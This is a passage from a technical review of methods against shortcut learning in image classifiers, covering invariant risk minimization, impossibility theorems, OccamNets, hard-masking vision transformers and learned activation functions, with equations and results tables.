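- Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) guesses the environments from a first network's errors.
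- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) receives the true environment labels and looks for features whose link to the label is the same in each.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape causal | Test accuracy, colour causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the causal feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

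Only IRM did well on both datasets without being told which feature was causal. The pooled training images have the same distribution in both datasets, so a method without environment labels should learn much the same rule from each. As expected, ordinary training and LfF relied mainly on colour in both cases, and EIIL relied on shape in both.

The same probabilities explain EIIL's reversal. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) shows that if the first network predicts from one feature alone, the split that makes that feature look least stable puts the examples where it matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. If that feature is colour, it matches the label in 100% of one group and 0% of the other, while shape matches the label 75% of the time in both (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15), so shape looks perfectly stable. Choosing shape is correct for Colored MNIST,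 but in the mirror image it discards the causal feature, which the first network had already found.

### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond their example to any joint distribution of inputs and labels. Given a causal model that generates the distribution, they construct another that generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original model.

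With one invariant feature $X_v$ and one spurious feature $X_s$, the proof simply exchanges their roles. The new model draws $X_s$ first, then the label given $X_s$, and finally $X_v$ given both:

$$P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y).$$

Each draw can be written as a causal equation with independent noise. In the example, the label's equation could use a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, with the label opposite to the colour if $u$ is below 0.15 and equal to it otherwise. If the original model has several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

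Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, reach a similar conclusion without requiring core features to be causes. They consider families of settings in which the relationship between the core features and the label is fixed and only the relationship between the spurious features and the label varies. They prove that for any learning algorithm there is a family in which the algorithm, trained on data from one setting, is at most 50% accurate in another, even though a single predictor is 90% accurate in every setting. The proof uses two families that have one data distribution in common. Any model that beats chance in every setting of one family does worse than chance in some setting of the other, and training data from the shared distribution cannot show which family they came from.

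These theorems hold for any architecture, loss function and amount of data. But a method can succeed on a particular dataset if it happens to favour the right features, and relying on the colour still works best when the test data resemble the training data.

The theorems also allow a network to learn both features. An engineer could design the network to store shape and colour in separate parts, but would need further information to decide which part to switch off.

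### Information that can break the tie

In Lin and colleagues' example, environment labels make it possible to tell whether shape or colour is the cause, because they show which feature has a stable link to the label. If shape is the cause, it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If colour is the cause, it matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the rate for shape differs between them.

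Comparing environments can identify the invariant features only if the spurious link differs between them. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a number $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In one class of shifts, the data needed grow in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, so environments that differ half as much require four times as many examples. A few diverse environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the invariant feature is identifiable but, under an unproven hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can find it.

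An auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of a recording, can sometimes replace environment labels. Lin and colleagues' training method needs this variable to meet two conditions in order to identify the invariant features. First, the variable must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, which rules out a direct cause or effect of the label. Second, it must be possible to use the variable to divide the data into groups across which each spurious feature's link to the label changes.

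In one test, networks trained on satellite data from other continents had to classify land cover in Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues say climate did less well because it helps predict land cover itself, which violates their first condition. The variable must also be informative enough. When they trained networks to recognise smiling faces, with gender as the unrecorded spurious feature, using one other annotation left worst-case accuracy at 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. Using seven raised it to 67.3%.

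Interventions provide more direct evidence. If someone recolours the digits and repeats the labelling process, the labels will change only if colour is a cause. Someone who edits the images but keeps the old labels, as in background swapping, is assuming that the edited feature is not a cause rather than testing whether it is.

Human knowledge can also show which features are causal, even if nobody can name the spurious one. Puli and colleagues use corruptions that destroy features a person knows are relevant, such as shuffling patches of an image so that the animal's shape disappears. A network that still predicts the label from the shuffled image must be using something else, and a second network can then learn not to rely on it. A person has to judge whether the corruption removes the core feature and leaves the spurious one.

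The remaining option is to restrict which causal models are possible. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) notes that identifying causal arrows from observations alone requires an assumption such as additive noise, meaning that each variable equals some function of its causes plus independent noise. An inductive bias in a network can serve the same purpose. If spurious features are always easier to learn than causal ones, a network designed to avoid relying on easy features will choose correctly, but the examples cannot confirm that assumption.

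### Whether real data favour some guesses

Theorems of this kind describe the worst case, and real problems may be easier. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this argument about an older result, which states that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems. Most of those problems have essentially random labels, but real datasets contain simple regularities, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Even networks designed for images generalised to tabular data on subjects such as airline delays.

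This is good evidence that one inductive bias can suit many tasks, but Goldblum and colleagues treat failures on data with a different distribution as a separate question. A preference for simplicity also can't decide between the two accounts of the coloured digits. They are equally simple, because each has one feature that causes the label and one that the label causes.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, propose a more specific assumption for classifying graphs, such as molecules. The spurious feature's link to the label must vary between environments, and the same feature must have the stronger link in all of them. They argue that this is realistic and resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. It does not seem to resolve it, because colour has the stronger link in both environments and the assumption holds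 whichever feature is causal. Their guarantee also requires a helper network to divide the training data suitably, so the missing information must come from that condition. Their method still worked well in practice, reaching 72.5% accuracy when the spurious part of the graph had a strength of 0.9 and the causal part 0.7, while no rival exceeded 46.2%.

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger empirical support. XRM trains two networks on different halves of the data and makes each imitate the other's confident mistakes. This is meant to make both networks rely on the spurious feature, on the assumption that spurious features are easier and faster to learn. The examples that either network then misclassifies form the inferred minority group. Across four standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds, average worst-group accuracy was 80.4%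 with these inferred groups and 80.6% with human annotations, compared with 67.3% with neither.

The assumption therefore holds well on those benchmarks. But researchers tend to use such datasets because ordinary training fails on them, so an easy spurious feature is likely from the start. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) changed the noise in Colored MNIST so that shape, still the causal feature, predicted the label better than colour did. The accuracy of a method that looks for the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9% to 51.0%, although the task had become easier. Five methods that compare environments all improved, from 68–70% to 72–84%.

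Tuning can also introduce extra information. Pezeshki and colleagues report that an earlier method for inferring groups reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds if its first network stopped training at exactly the right moment, and 68% otherwise. Finding that moment required validation images with human group labels, so the method still depended on those labels.

A design that uses no such information, in training or in tuning, relies on a guess about what spurious features look like, and different designs rely on conflicting guesses. The early exits of Shrestha and colleagues favour features that a network can compute in a few layers, whereas XRM treats the features that networks learn most easily as suspect. Either guess can be right for a particular dataset. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state these assumptions explicitly, and researchers can use their mirror-image dataset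 to test what happens when an assumption is false.

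## Limiting how much depth and how much of the image a network uses

Shrestha and colleagues based OccamNets on a guess that core features can be computed in a few layers and occupy a small part of the image. The networks are named after Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest adequate explanation. Their early exits and modified pooling encourage simple solutions, but an OccamNet can still use every layer and every location in the image.

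In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built a network for answering questions about images, with "inductive biases and restrictions in the architecture" to defend against dataset bias. Existing systems had learned that the answer to "What color is the...?" is usually "white", and often answered without using the picture. Shrestha and colleagues call their 2022 paper, published more than four years later, the first to explore architectural inductive biases as a defence against dataset bias, but that claim is too broad.

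One part of their network, GVQA, uses the question to predict what kind of answer is needed, such as a colour. Another part identifies concepts in the image. This second part receives the question without its opening words, so it cannot link "What color is the" to a popular answer. On a test set with different answer frequencies from the training set, GVQA reached 31.3% accuracy, compared with 25.0% for the older network it is based on. On an ordinary test set, where guessing the popular answer helps, GVQA reached 48.2% and the older network 52.0%.

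*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also preceded OccamNets and used an attention module to separate objects from backgrounds. The new element in OccamNets was probably using early exits to counter shortcuts, since earlier researchers had used early exits mainly to save computation.

### The parts of an OccamNet

An OccamNet starts from a standard convolutional network such as ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks. Each block feeds an exit, a small set of extra layers that can classify the image without using later blocks. Shrestha and colleagues number the exits from 0 to 3.

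Each exit produces class activation maps, which give every location in a coarse grid a score for every class. The exit averages these scores over the grid to make its prediction. An extra loss discourages it from using many locations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CS} = \sum_{l=1}^{hw} \mathbb{1}(c_y^l < \bar{c}_y)\; \mathrm{KL}\!\left(c^l, \tfrac{1}{n_Y}\mathbf{1}\right).$$

Here $c^l$ is the set of class probabilities at location $l$, $c_y^l$ is the probability of the correct class there, $\bar{c}_y$ is the average of that probability over the $h \times w$ grid, and $n_Y$ is the number of classes. The factor $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 at locations where $c_y^l$ is below the average and 0 elsewhere. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities at a location are from uniform.

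Suppose there are ten classes and four locations, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the correct class. The average is 0.45, so the loss pushes the last two locations, which are below it, towards a probability of 0.1 for every class. A location with equal scores for all classes adds the same amount to each class's total, so it doesn't affect which class wins. But the loss doesn't use the object's position, so if the sea predicts "waterbird" more strongly than the gull does, the sea keeps its influence.

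The exits also learn from different images. The total classification loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each exit:

$$\mathcal{L}_O = \sum_{j=0}^{3} W_j\, \mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}_j, y), \qquad W_0 = p_0^{3}, \qquad W_j = 1 - \hat{g}_{j-1} + 0.1 \ \text{ for } j \geq 1.$$

The weight $W_0$ increases with $p_0$, the probability that exit 0 gives to the correct class. Images that exit 0 already classifies well therefore count most in its training, which makes it specialise in easy cues. Its gradient does not reach the block below, so it cannot damage the features that later exits need. Exit 0, which is discarded after training, resembles the companion networks that other methods train to absorb shortcuts.

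The number $\hat{g}_j$ comes from a gate, a small classifier that estimates whether exit $j$ is right about an image. A low estimate at one exit gives the image a high weight at the next, so deeper exits learn more from images that shallower ones are likely to get wrong. The constant 0.1 keeps every image's weight above zero.

Each gate learns to output 1 when its exit predicts the correct label and 0 otherwise. The gate loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ divides the contribution of each kind of image by the square root of their number, which stops the commoner kind from dominating. If an exit fitted all its training images, its gate would learn to accept everything, so Shrestha and colleagues stop updating the gate's targets once the exit reaches a preset training accuracy. The full loss is

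$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_O + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{CS} + \mathcal{L}_G,$$

and the last term trains only the gates.

### An easy image and a hard one

Suppose someone trains an OccamNet on Waterbirds. The following invented numbers show what might happen to a gull over the sea and a gull in a forest:

| Quantity | Gull over the sea | Gull in a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 0's probability for "waterbird" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
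| Weight in training exit 0 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Gate 0's score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight in training exit 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gate 1's score | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Weight in training exit 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Both images pass through all four blocks during training. The gull over the sea mostly trains exit 0, which learns to detect water. The gull in the forest has almost no effect on exit 0, but at exit 1 it gets five times as much weight as the gull over the sea.

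When the network is in use, an image leaves at the first remaining exit whose gate gives a score of at least 0.5. An image like the gull over the sea leaves at exit 1, while one like the gull in the forest continues to exit 2 and leaves there if that gate's score is, say, 0.6. If no gate accepts an image, exit 3 classifies it. The gates have no labels at this stage, so they estimate from the image's features whether the exit's classification is correct.

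### Results on three biased datasets

Shrestha and colleagues tested OccamNets on three datasets:

- **Biased MNIST** places a handwritten digit in one cell of a five-by-five grid. Six spurious features each match the digit in 95% of the 50,000 training images: its size, its colour, the type and colour of the background texture, and the identity and colour of letters in other cells. In the test set, none of them helps to identify the digit.
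- **COCO-on-Places** pastes objects from nine classes onto scenes, so that birds, for example, mostly appear in front of trees. It has 7,200 small training images. The main test uses backgrounds that are familiar from training but not linked to the object.
- **Biased Action Recognition (BAR)** contains real photographs of six actions. Its 1,941 training images include no bias-conflicting examples. Climbers appear on rock in training, for instance, and on snowy slopes in the test.

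The strongest competing method was predictive group invariance (PGI), which trains a network to make similar predictions for the easy and hard groups within each class. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs, with ResNet-18 as the base network.

| Method | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.8% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| PGI | 48.6% | 42.7% | 53.6% |
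| OccamNet | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |
| OccamNet with PGI | 69.6% | 43.6% | 55.9% |

The improvement on Biased MNIST is large. On COCO-on-Places, the OccamNet clearly beat ordinary training, but its lead over PGI is within the variation between runs. On BAR, its differences from both methods are also within that variation. PGI had the advantage of true group labels on the first two datasets, while the OccamNet used none. The OccamNet also lost little accuracy on the version of the COCO-on-Places test that keeps the usual backgrounds, scoring 84.0% compared with 84.9% for ordinary training and 77.5% for PGI.

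An OccamNet with 12 million weights, the same number as the ordinary network, did slightly better than the original OccamNet with 8 million, so the original's smaller size does not explain the benefit. The same changes also helped two other convolutional networks, raising accuracy on Biased MNIST from 34.4% to 59.2% for EfficientNet-B2 and from 40.4% to 49.9% for MobileNet-v3.

The OccamNet learned to ignore the spurious letters in other cells, since it was about 65% accurate whether or not they matched the digit. But it still relied on the digit's colour and size. Its accuracy was 96.3% when the digit had its usual colour and 61.5% when it did not, and the figures for size were 94.6% and 61.7%. Using fewer locations can remove a distraction elsewhere in the image, but it can't separate a digit's shape from its colour, because both are in the same place.

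### Where the benefit comes from

Shrestha and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time:

| Version | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| Full OccamNet | 65.0% | 43.4% |
| Only one exit, at the end | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| No loss to suppress locations | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Equal weights for all images | 66.3% | 40.8% |

The additional exits and the suppression loss both matter a lot. The weights that send hard images deeper matter less, and on Biased MNIST the network did slightly better without them, so most of the gain there must come from the other changes. This matters because such weights resemble reweighting, which is a dataset correction.

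The networks stopped early on many images. The next table shows the share of images that left at each exit and what the accuracy would have been if every image had used that exit.

| Dataset | Share leaving at exits 1, 2 and 3 | Accuracy of exits 1, 2 and 3 on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 59.8%, 26.9%, 13.3% | 65.1%, 65.5%, 65.5% |
| COCO-on-Places | 36.5%, 13.9%, 49.6% | 42.4%, 43.4%, 41.4% |
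| BAR | 23.7%, 20.3%, 55.9% | 47.4%, 52.3%, 52.5% |

The accuracy gain came from training with several exits, not from stopping early. On Biased MNIST, exit 3 alone would have scored 65.5%, about the same as the whole system, whereas a network trained with only a final exit scored 35.9%. The losses at the early exits may help by forcing the shared early layers to represent the digit.

The gates are a weak point. In one run on the main COCO-on-Places test, gate 1 released 39.4% of the images, and exit 1 classified only 27.5% of those correctly, compared with 40.1% of all the images. When the usual pairs of object and background remained in place, the gate released 54.6% of the images, and the exit classified 94.7% of those correctly. With entirely new backgrounds, the gate released 13.1%. This suggests that the gate had learned to rely on familiar backgrounds, which is itself a shortcut.

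Exit 0, by contrast, behaved as intended. Its accuracy was 67.2% with the usual backgrounds and 11.2% on the main test, which is no better than guessing among nine classes.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the design reduces accuracy on less biased data by training both networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The OccamNet's top five predictions included the correct class 92.1% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary network. The small difference is encouraging, but including the correct class among five guesses from 100 classes is much easier than identifying it in one guess from ImageNet's usual 1,000.

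### How far the assumptions hold

A preference for simplicity can favour the wrong feature, because colour is usually simpler to detect than shape. OccamNets partly avoid this problem by letting exit 0 specialise in the easiest cues and then discarding that exit. The design relies on two guesses, that the easiest features are suspect and that the core feature is still simple enough for a fairly shallow exit.

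*DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent support for limiting depth. It studied fully connected networks with three, four and five layers on a version of Colored MNIST, measuring how well a linear classifier could read the digit and the colour from the last hidden layer. In untrained networks, both became harder to read as depth increased, the digit more quickly than the colour. After some training, the digit was still easier to read in the three-layer network than in the five-layer one.

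They explain this with a theorem about features that predict the label equally well. The theorem assumes that each layer discards some of the dimensions available to represent the input, so a feature that needs more dimensions is less likely to survive in a deep network. This is a reason to prefer shallow networks only if the core feature needs more dimensions than the spurious one. For example, a digit's shape probably needs more dimensions than its colour.

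Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues then trained a deep and a shallow network together, and the deep one learned the shortcut. In an OccamNet, the shallowest exit, exit 0, learns it instead. The two results are compatible if depth is only one influence, since the weights in an OccamNet push exit 0 towards easy images whatever its depth. The same researchers also found that a shallow network may be unable to represent a complicated core feature, so they trained a deeper one to make the final predictions.

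Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from studies in which models with fewer weights, or with less training, relied more on biases. They reply that the research on compressed models did not examine depth. That distinction is fair, but it leaves open how much an image classifier can shrink before it can use only shortcuts.

The experimental evidence for OccamNets is also limited. Two of the three biased datasets are synthetic, and accuracy barely improved on the one with real photographs. For both synthetic datasets, Shrestha and colleagues tuned their settings on validation images without the spurious correlations, and engineers often can't obtain such images. The OccamNet may depend less on this tuning than competing methods do, because changing its main setting, the accuracy threshold for training the gates, altered accuracy on those datasets by only one or two percentage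 points.

No one seems to have independently retested OccamNets. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues discuss the design but leave it out of their main comparisons. Their results on BAR cannot substitute for a retest, because their training sets included 1% or 5% bias-conflicting images.

### Hiding parts of the image instead of weighting them

An OccamNet that predicts from a single location can still use the background. A convolutional layer computes each value from a small neighbourhood, and stacking layers enlarges that neighbourhood. When the network computes its class activation maps, the values at the gull's location may therefore contain information about the sea. In a vision transformer, attention can mix information from the whole image in the first layer.

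Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, use the term late masking for methods that select regions after this mixing. If $h_p(x)$ is the grid of features and $h_s(x)$ the weight of each location, late masking computes

$$y = g\big(h_p(x) \odot h_s(x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $g$ is the final classifier. Setting a weight to zero removes the background's own location but not the traces of it in the features of the bird.

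Many attention methods never reduce weights to exactly zero. The module of Wang and colleagues for convolutional networks multiplies each feature value by $\operatorname{sigmoid}(z)$ to get its causal part and by $1 - \operatorname{sigmoid}(z)$ to get the rest. The causal part therefore keeps 12% of a background value whose $z$ is $-2$. The inhibited self-attention of van der Wal and colleagues makes such weights much smaller, but still slightly above zero.

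Aniraj and colleagues instead apply the mask before the second network processes the image. In their design, iFAM, a first transformer looks at the whole image and marks each patch $i$ with $s_i = 1$ (keep) or $s_i = 0$ (hide). A second transformer then classifies the image with a modified attention formula:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V.$$

The matrix product $QK^\top$ holds the matching scores between patches, $D$ is a scaling constant and $V$ holds the information that patches pass to each other. The matrix $M$ adds zero to the score of a pair of patches if the first stage kept both, and $-\infty$ if it hid either one. Suppose a patch on the bird has scaled matching scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three patches, and the first stage hid the last one, which shows the sea. Ordinary attention gives the three patches weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The mask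 changes the last score to $-\infty$, so the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and exactly 0. Because the same mask applies in every layer, nothing in the hidden patches can reach the prediction through the second network.

A comparison using human-supplied outlines shows how much it matters when a network discards the background. Networks learned to recognise 200 bird species from ordinary photographs and were then tested on birds placed against misleading backgrounds. A network that hid everything outside the outline from the start was 88.8% accurate, while one that applied the outline only to its final features was 74.8% accurate. Both were about 91% accurate on ordinary photographs.

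iFAM has to find the object without outlines. Its first stage divides the image into background and a chosen number of parts, such as a bird's head and wing. It learns from class labels and from extra losses that favour coherent parts with a consistent meaning across images. Choosing whether to keep a patch is an all-or-nothing decision, which normally gives no useful gradient. The network therefore uses the hard mask to make its prediction but a soft version to compute the gradient, so classification errors can still improve the selection.

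On the 200-species test, iFAM reached 86.1%, close to the network with human outlines. Aniraj and colleagues also tested it on MetaShift, where training photographs mostly show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, while all the test photographs are indoors. Removing or changing parts of the design had these effects:

| Version | 200 species, misleading backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
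| Full iFAM | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft masks instead of hard ones | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| No losses to shape the parts, one part only | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No second stage | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Hiding the background completely is therefore only slightly better than greatly reducing its weight, provided the reduction happens before the second network mixes the patches. The second stage and the losses that shape the parts matter much more.

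On Waterbirds, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 97.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same transformer, pretrained on unlabelled images with the DINOv2 system, achieved 95.8%, so most of the improvement over older results on that benchmark comes from the pretraining. The advantage of masking is clearer on ImageNet-9, where the gap in accuracy between images with suitable and random backgrounds was 2.4 percentage points for iFAM and 6.0 for the DINOv2 transformer of the same size. iFAM was also 84.3% accurate on the full ImageNet, a far more demanding test than the one for OccamNets. iFAM's two stages take roughly 30% more computation than one transformer if the object covers 30% of the image.

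The guarantee in iFAM applies only to the contents of the hidden patches. The first stage still receives the background, and its choice of patches can itself carry information. If it kept the upper half of every image with water and the lower half of every other image, the choice of half would reveal the background even if the kept patches showed none of it. Aniraj and colleagues note that earlier systems of this kind could encode the class in this way. The losses that encourage coherent parts make this less likely, but they add assumptions. One loss treats the edges of an image as probable background, and Aniraj and colleagues had to switch it off for chest X-rays.

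The first stage can also select the wrong things. With eight parts instead of four on MetaShift, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings, and worst-group accuracy was only 78.8%. Removing that part after training raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7%. Because the parts are explicit, someone can look at a few images, notice the mistake and correct it without retraining. A program can also find such parts by leaving each one out in turn, but it needs suitable validation images.

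Spurious features close to the core feature are harder to remove. Aniraj and colleagues trained iFAM to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays, where a drainage tube often means that a doctor has already treated the condition. In the hardest group, iFAM scored 65.9 and its first stage alone scored 48.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Dropping the part that covered the centre of the chest, along with patches that matched their assigned part poorly, raised iFAM's score to 69.0. A tube that crosses the collapsed lung would remain visible, as the colour of a digit does in Biased MNIST.

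## Changing the activation function to change which features are preferred

Engineers can change how complex a function a network tends to learn. This may help when hiding parts of an image cannot separate two features, such as a digit's shape and its colour. Colour is usually the simpler feature, so a network with a weaker bias towards simple functions may rely on it less. Teney and colleagues adjust this bias by learning a new activation function for each dataset. They argue that the ReLU, a popular activation function, contributes more to the bias than gradient descent does.

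### Evidence from untrained networks

A hidden layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes

$$\phi(Wx + b),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and $b$, and the activation function $\phi$ acts on each number separately. Without $\phi$, extra layers would add nothing. A layer that computes $2x + 1$ followed by one that computes $3x - 2$ gives $6x + 1$, which a single layer could compute. The activation function therefore determines what kinds of curves and jumps a network can easily produce.

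The idea grew out of *Neural Redshift*, in which Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of untrained networks. One measure is the average frequency in a network's pattern of outputs, with each frequency weighted by its strength. For example, a pattern made of two waves, one with frequency 1 and strength 3 and the other with frequency 5 and strength 1, scores $(3 \times 1 + 1 \times 5)/4 = 2$.

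Large weights made the tanh and sine networks complex but not the ReLU ones. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 8 only multiplies its output by 8, so the function keeps its shape. The same change turns tanh's gradual rise into nearly a step. As $z$ goes from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, $\tanh(z)$ rises from $-0.46$ to $0.46$, but $\tanh(8z)$ rises from about $-1$ to about 1. A network built from such steps can give very different outputs for similar inputs.

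Components other than the activation function also affect how complex a network's functions are. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, biased every kind of network towards simple functions. Multiplying internal signals by each other, as attention does, made the functions more complex, while width had no effect.

These preferences persisted after training. In one task, networks had to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by $M$ was in the lower half of its range. As the sum increases, the answer alternates faster for smaller $M$. ReLU networks could fit the training data for $M = 10$, 7 and 4 but worked on new examples only for $M = 10$. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a constant that multiplies the activation function's input. The best constant was larger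 for smaller $M$.

They also built a network whose random weights favour no frequency over any other. Gradient descent could train it, but it generalised too badly to be practical. This is good evidence that gradient descent alone does not give networks a useful preference for simplicity.

Gradient descent still matters, and Teney and colleagues say that their results do not invalidate research on its biases. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated the most common test accuracy among all the networks that fit a given training set and compared it with the accuracy that gradient descent reaches. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, gradient descent was better by 30.2 percentage points with 30 training images, 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. The architecture therefore seems to explain more of the accuracy as the training set grows, but gradient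 descent still adds a lot. These networks could only use weights of $+1$ and $-1$, and the study measured ordinary test accuracy, so it provides little direct evidence about shortcuts.

### How to learn an activation function

Teney and colleagues represent the activation function as a linear spline, a curve made of straight segments between control points. They typically space about 50 points evenly between $-5$ and $5$, and the height of the curve at each point is adjustable. If the heights at 1.0 and 1.2 are 0.5 and 0.9, the function's value at 1.1 is 0.7. Beyond the last point on either side, the curve stays flat. By default, every unit in the network uses the same curve.

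If the heights and the weights changed together in one training run, the final curve might suit only that network. The method avoids this by using two nested loops. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $\psi$ the heights of the spline. Each episode has four steps:

1. Draw new random weights and a new split of the data into a training part $\mathcal{T}'$ and a validation part $\mathcal{V}$.
2. In the inner loop, keep the spline fixed and train the weights on $\mathcal{T}'$ by repeating $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal{T}'}(\theta, \psi)$.
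3. In the outer loop, measure the trained network's loss on $\mathcal{V}$ and adjust the spline once to reduce it, $\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta' \nabla_\psi L_{\mathcal{V}}(\theta(\psi), \psi)$.
4. Begin the next episode with the new spline and a slightly longer inner loop, or stop if validation performance has become worse.

The trained weights are written $\theta(\psi)$ because they depend on the spline. Computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through every inner training step, which takes far too much memory, so Teney and colleagues usually differentiate through only the last five. The search often ends in a poor local solution, so they repeat it with different settings and keep the spline that gives the best validation performance when they retrain a network from scratch. The spline is then fixed, and engineers can use it like any other activation function.

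On a task using Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy was 53.1% with ReLU and 57.2% with a learned activation function. Accuracy was still 56.7% when the outer loop reduced the training loss instead of the validation loss, so most of the benefit in this test came from being able to change the function's shape. Validation data can have a much larger effect if they differ from the training data in a useful way, as in the shortcut experiment below.

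### Measuring complexity by total variation

To compare trained networks, Teney and colleagues measure how much the output goes up and down between pairs of training examples. They draw a straight line from one example to another in the space of inputs, evaluate the network $f$ at points $x_0, \dots, x_n$ along it, and add up the changes:

$$\text{TV}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \left| f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i) \right| \right].$$

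The average is over 200 lines with 100 points each, and the two ends of each line have different labels. Before adding up the changes, they subtract the straight line that connects the first and last outputs. Three invented functions with five points each show the effect:

| Function | Outputs | Sum of changes | Sum after subtracting the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0 |
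| Single step | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Zigzag | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

For the single step, subtracting the line leaves 0, −0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the absolute changes are 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Without the subtraction, the step would get the same score as the steady rise.

The search for an activation function only reduces validation loss, and the score helps to explain the result afterwards. One weakness of the score is that it doubles when all of a network's outputs are doubled, even though the function is no more intricate. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adapted the score to CLIP models and found no consistent trend. When they smoothed the ReLUs in a CLIP model based on ResNet-50, the score stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. Their own measure, which divides the model's sensitivity to coarse image patterns by its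 sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

### The collage experiment

Teney and colleagues tested whether an activation function can change which feature a network uses. Each training image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10, whose classes include cats and ships. Each of the ten labels goes with one digit and one class of photograph, so a network can predict the label from either part of the image, and the training set contains no bias-conflicting examples.

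Two test sets show which tile the network uses. In one, the digit matches the label and the photograph comes from a random class. In the other, the photograph matches the label and the digit is random. A fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer of 32 units used only the digit. When only the photograph matched the label, its accuracy was no better than chance (10%).

Teney and colleagues then learned two activation functions, using a different validation set for each. In one set only the digit matched the label, and in the other only the photograph did. Networks with these functions trained on the same ambiguous images as before, but each relied more on the tile that matched the label in the validation set used to learn its activation function. Collages of MNIST digits and photographs of house numbers gave similar results, although the difference during training was less clear.

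The shift was slightly clearer when Teney and colleagues also used spectral normalisation to limit the size of each layer's weights. They had expected this, because *Neural Redshift* found that the effect of many activation functions depends on weight size. The experiment is strong evidence that the activation function influences which feature a network learns, since the training images give no reason to prefer one tile over the other.

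However, the effect was limited. A network with the activation function learned for photographs was still less accurate on the photographs than a ReLU network trained on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. If trained for long enough, the network with the learned activation function also went back to relying mainly on the digit. The reported results therefore depend on early stopping, which selects the version of the network with the best validation accuracy during training.

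This drift weakens the case that architecture matters much more than gradient descent. The experiment supports Teney and colleagues' conclusion that the preference for simple features is not an inevitable effect of stochastic gradient descent, but they also acknowledge that training dynamics matter. The drift resembles the competition that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed in a ReLU network, where learning the spurious feature suppresses the core feature.

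The validation set is a more serious limitation in practice. The impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that the training images cannot show which tile matters, so the validation images have to supply that information. To make them, someone must know both features and be able to vary one without the other. Anyone who can do that for enough images could also correct the dataset by adding them to the training set. A spline has only about 50 adjustable numbers, so it might need fewer such images, but the experiment did not test this. Teney and colleagues do not present the technique as a ready solution to changes in the data.

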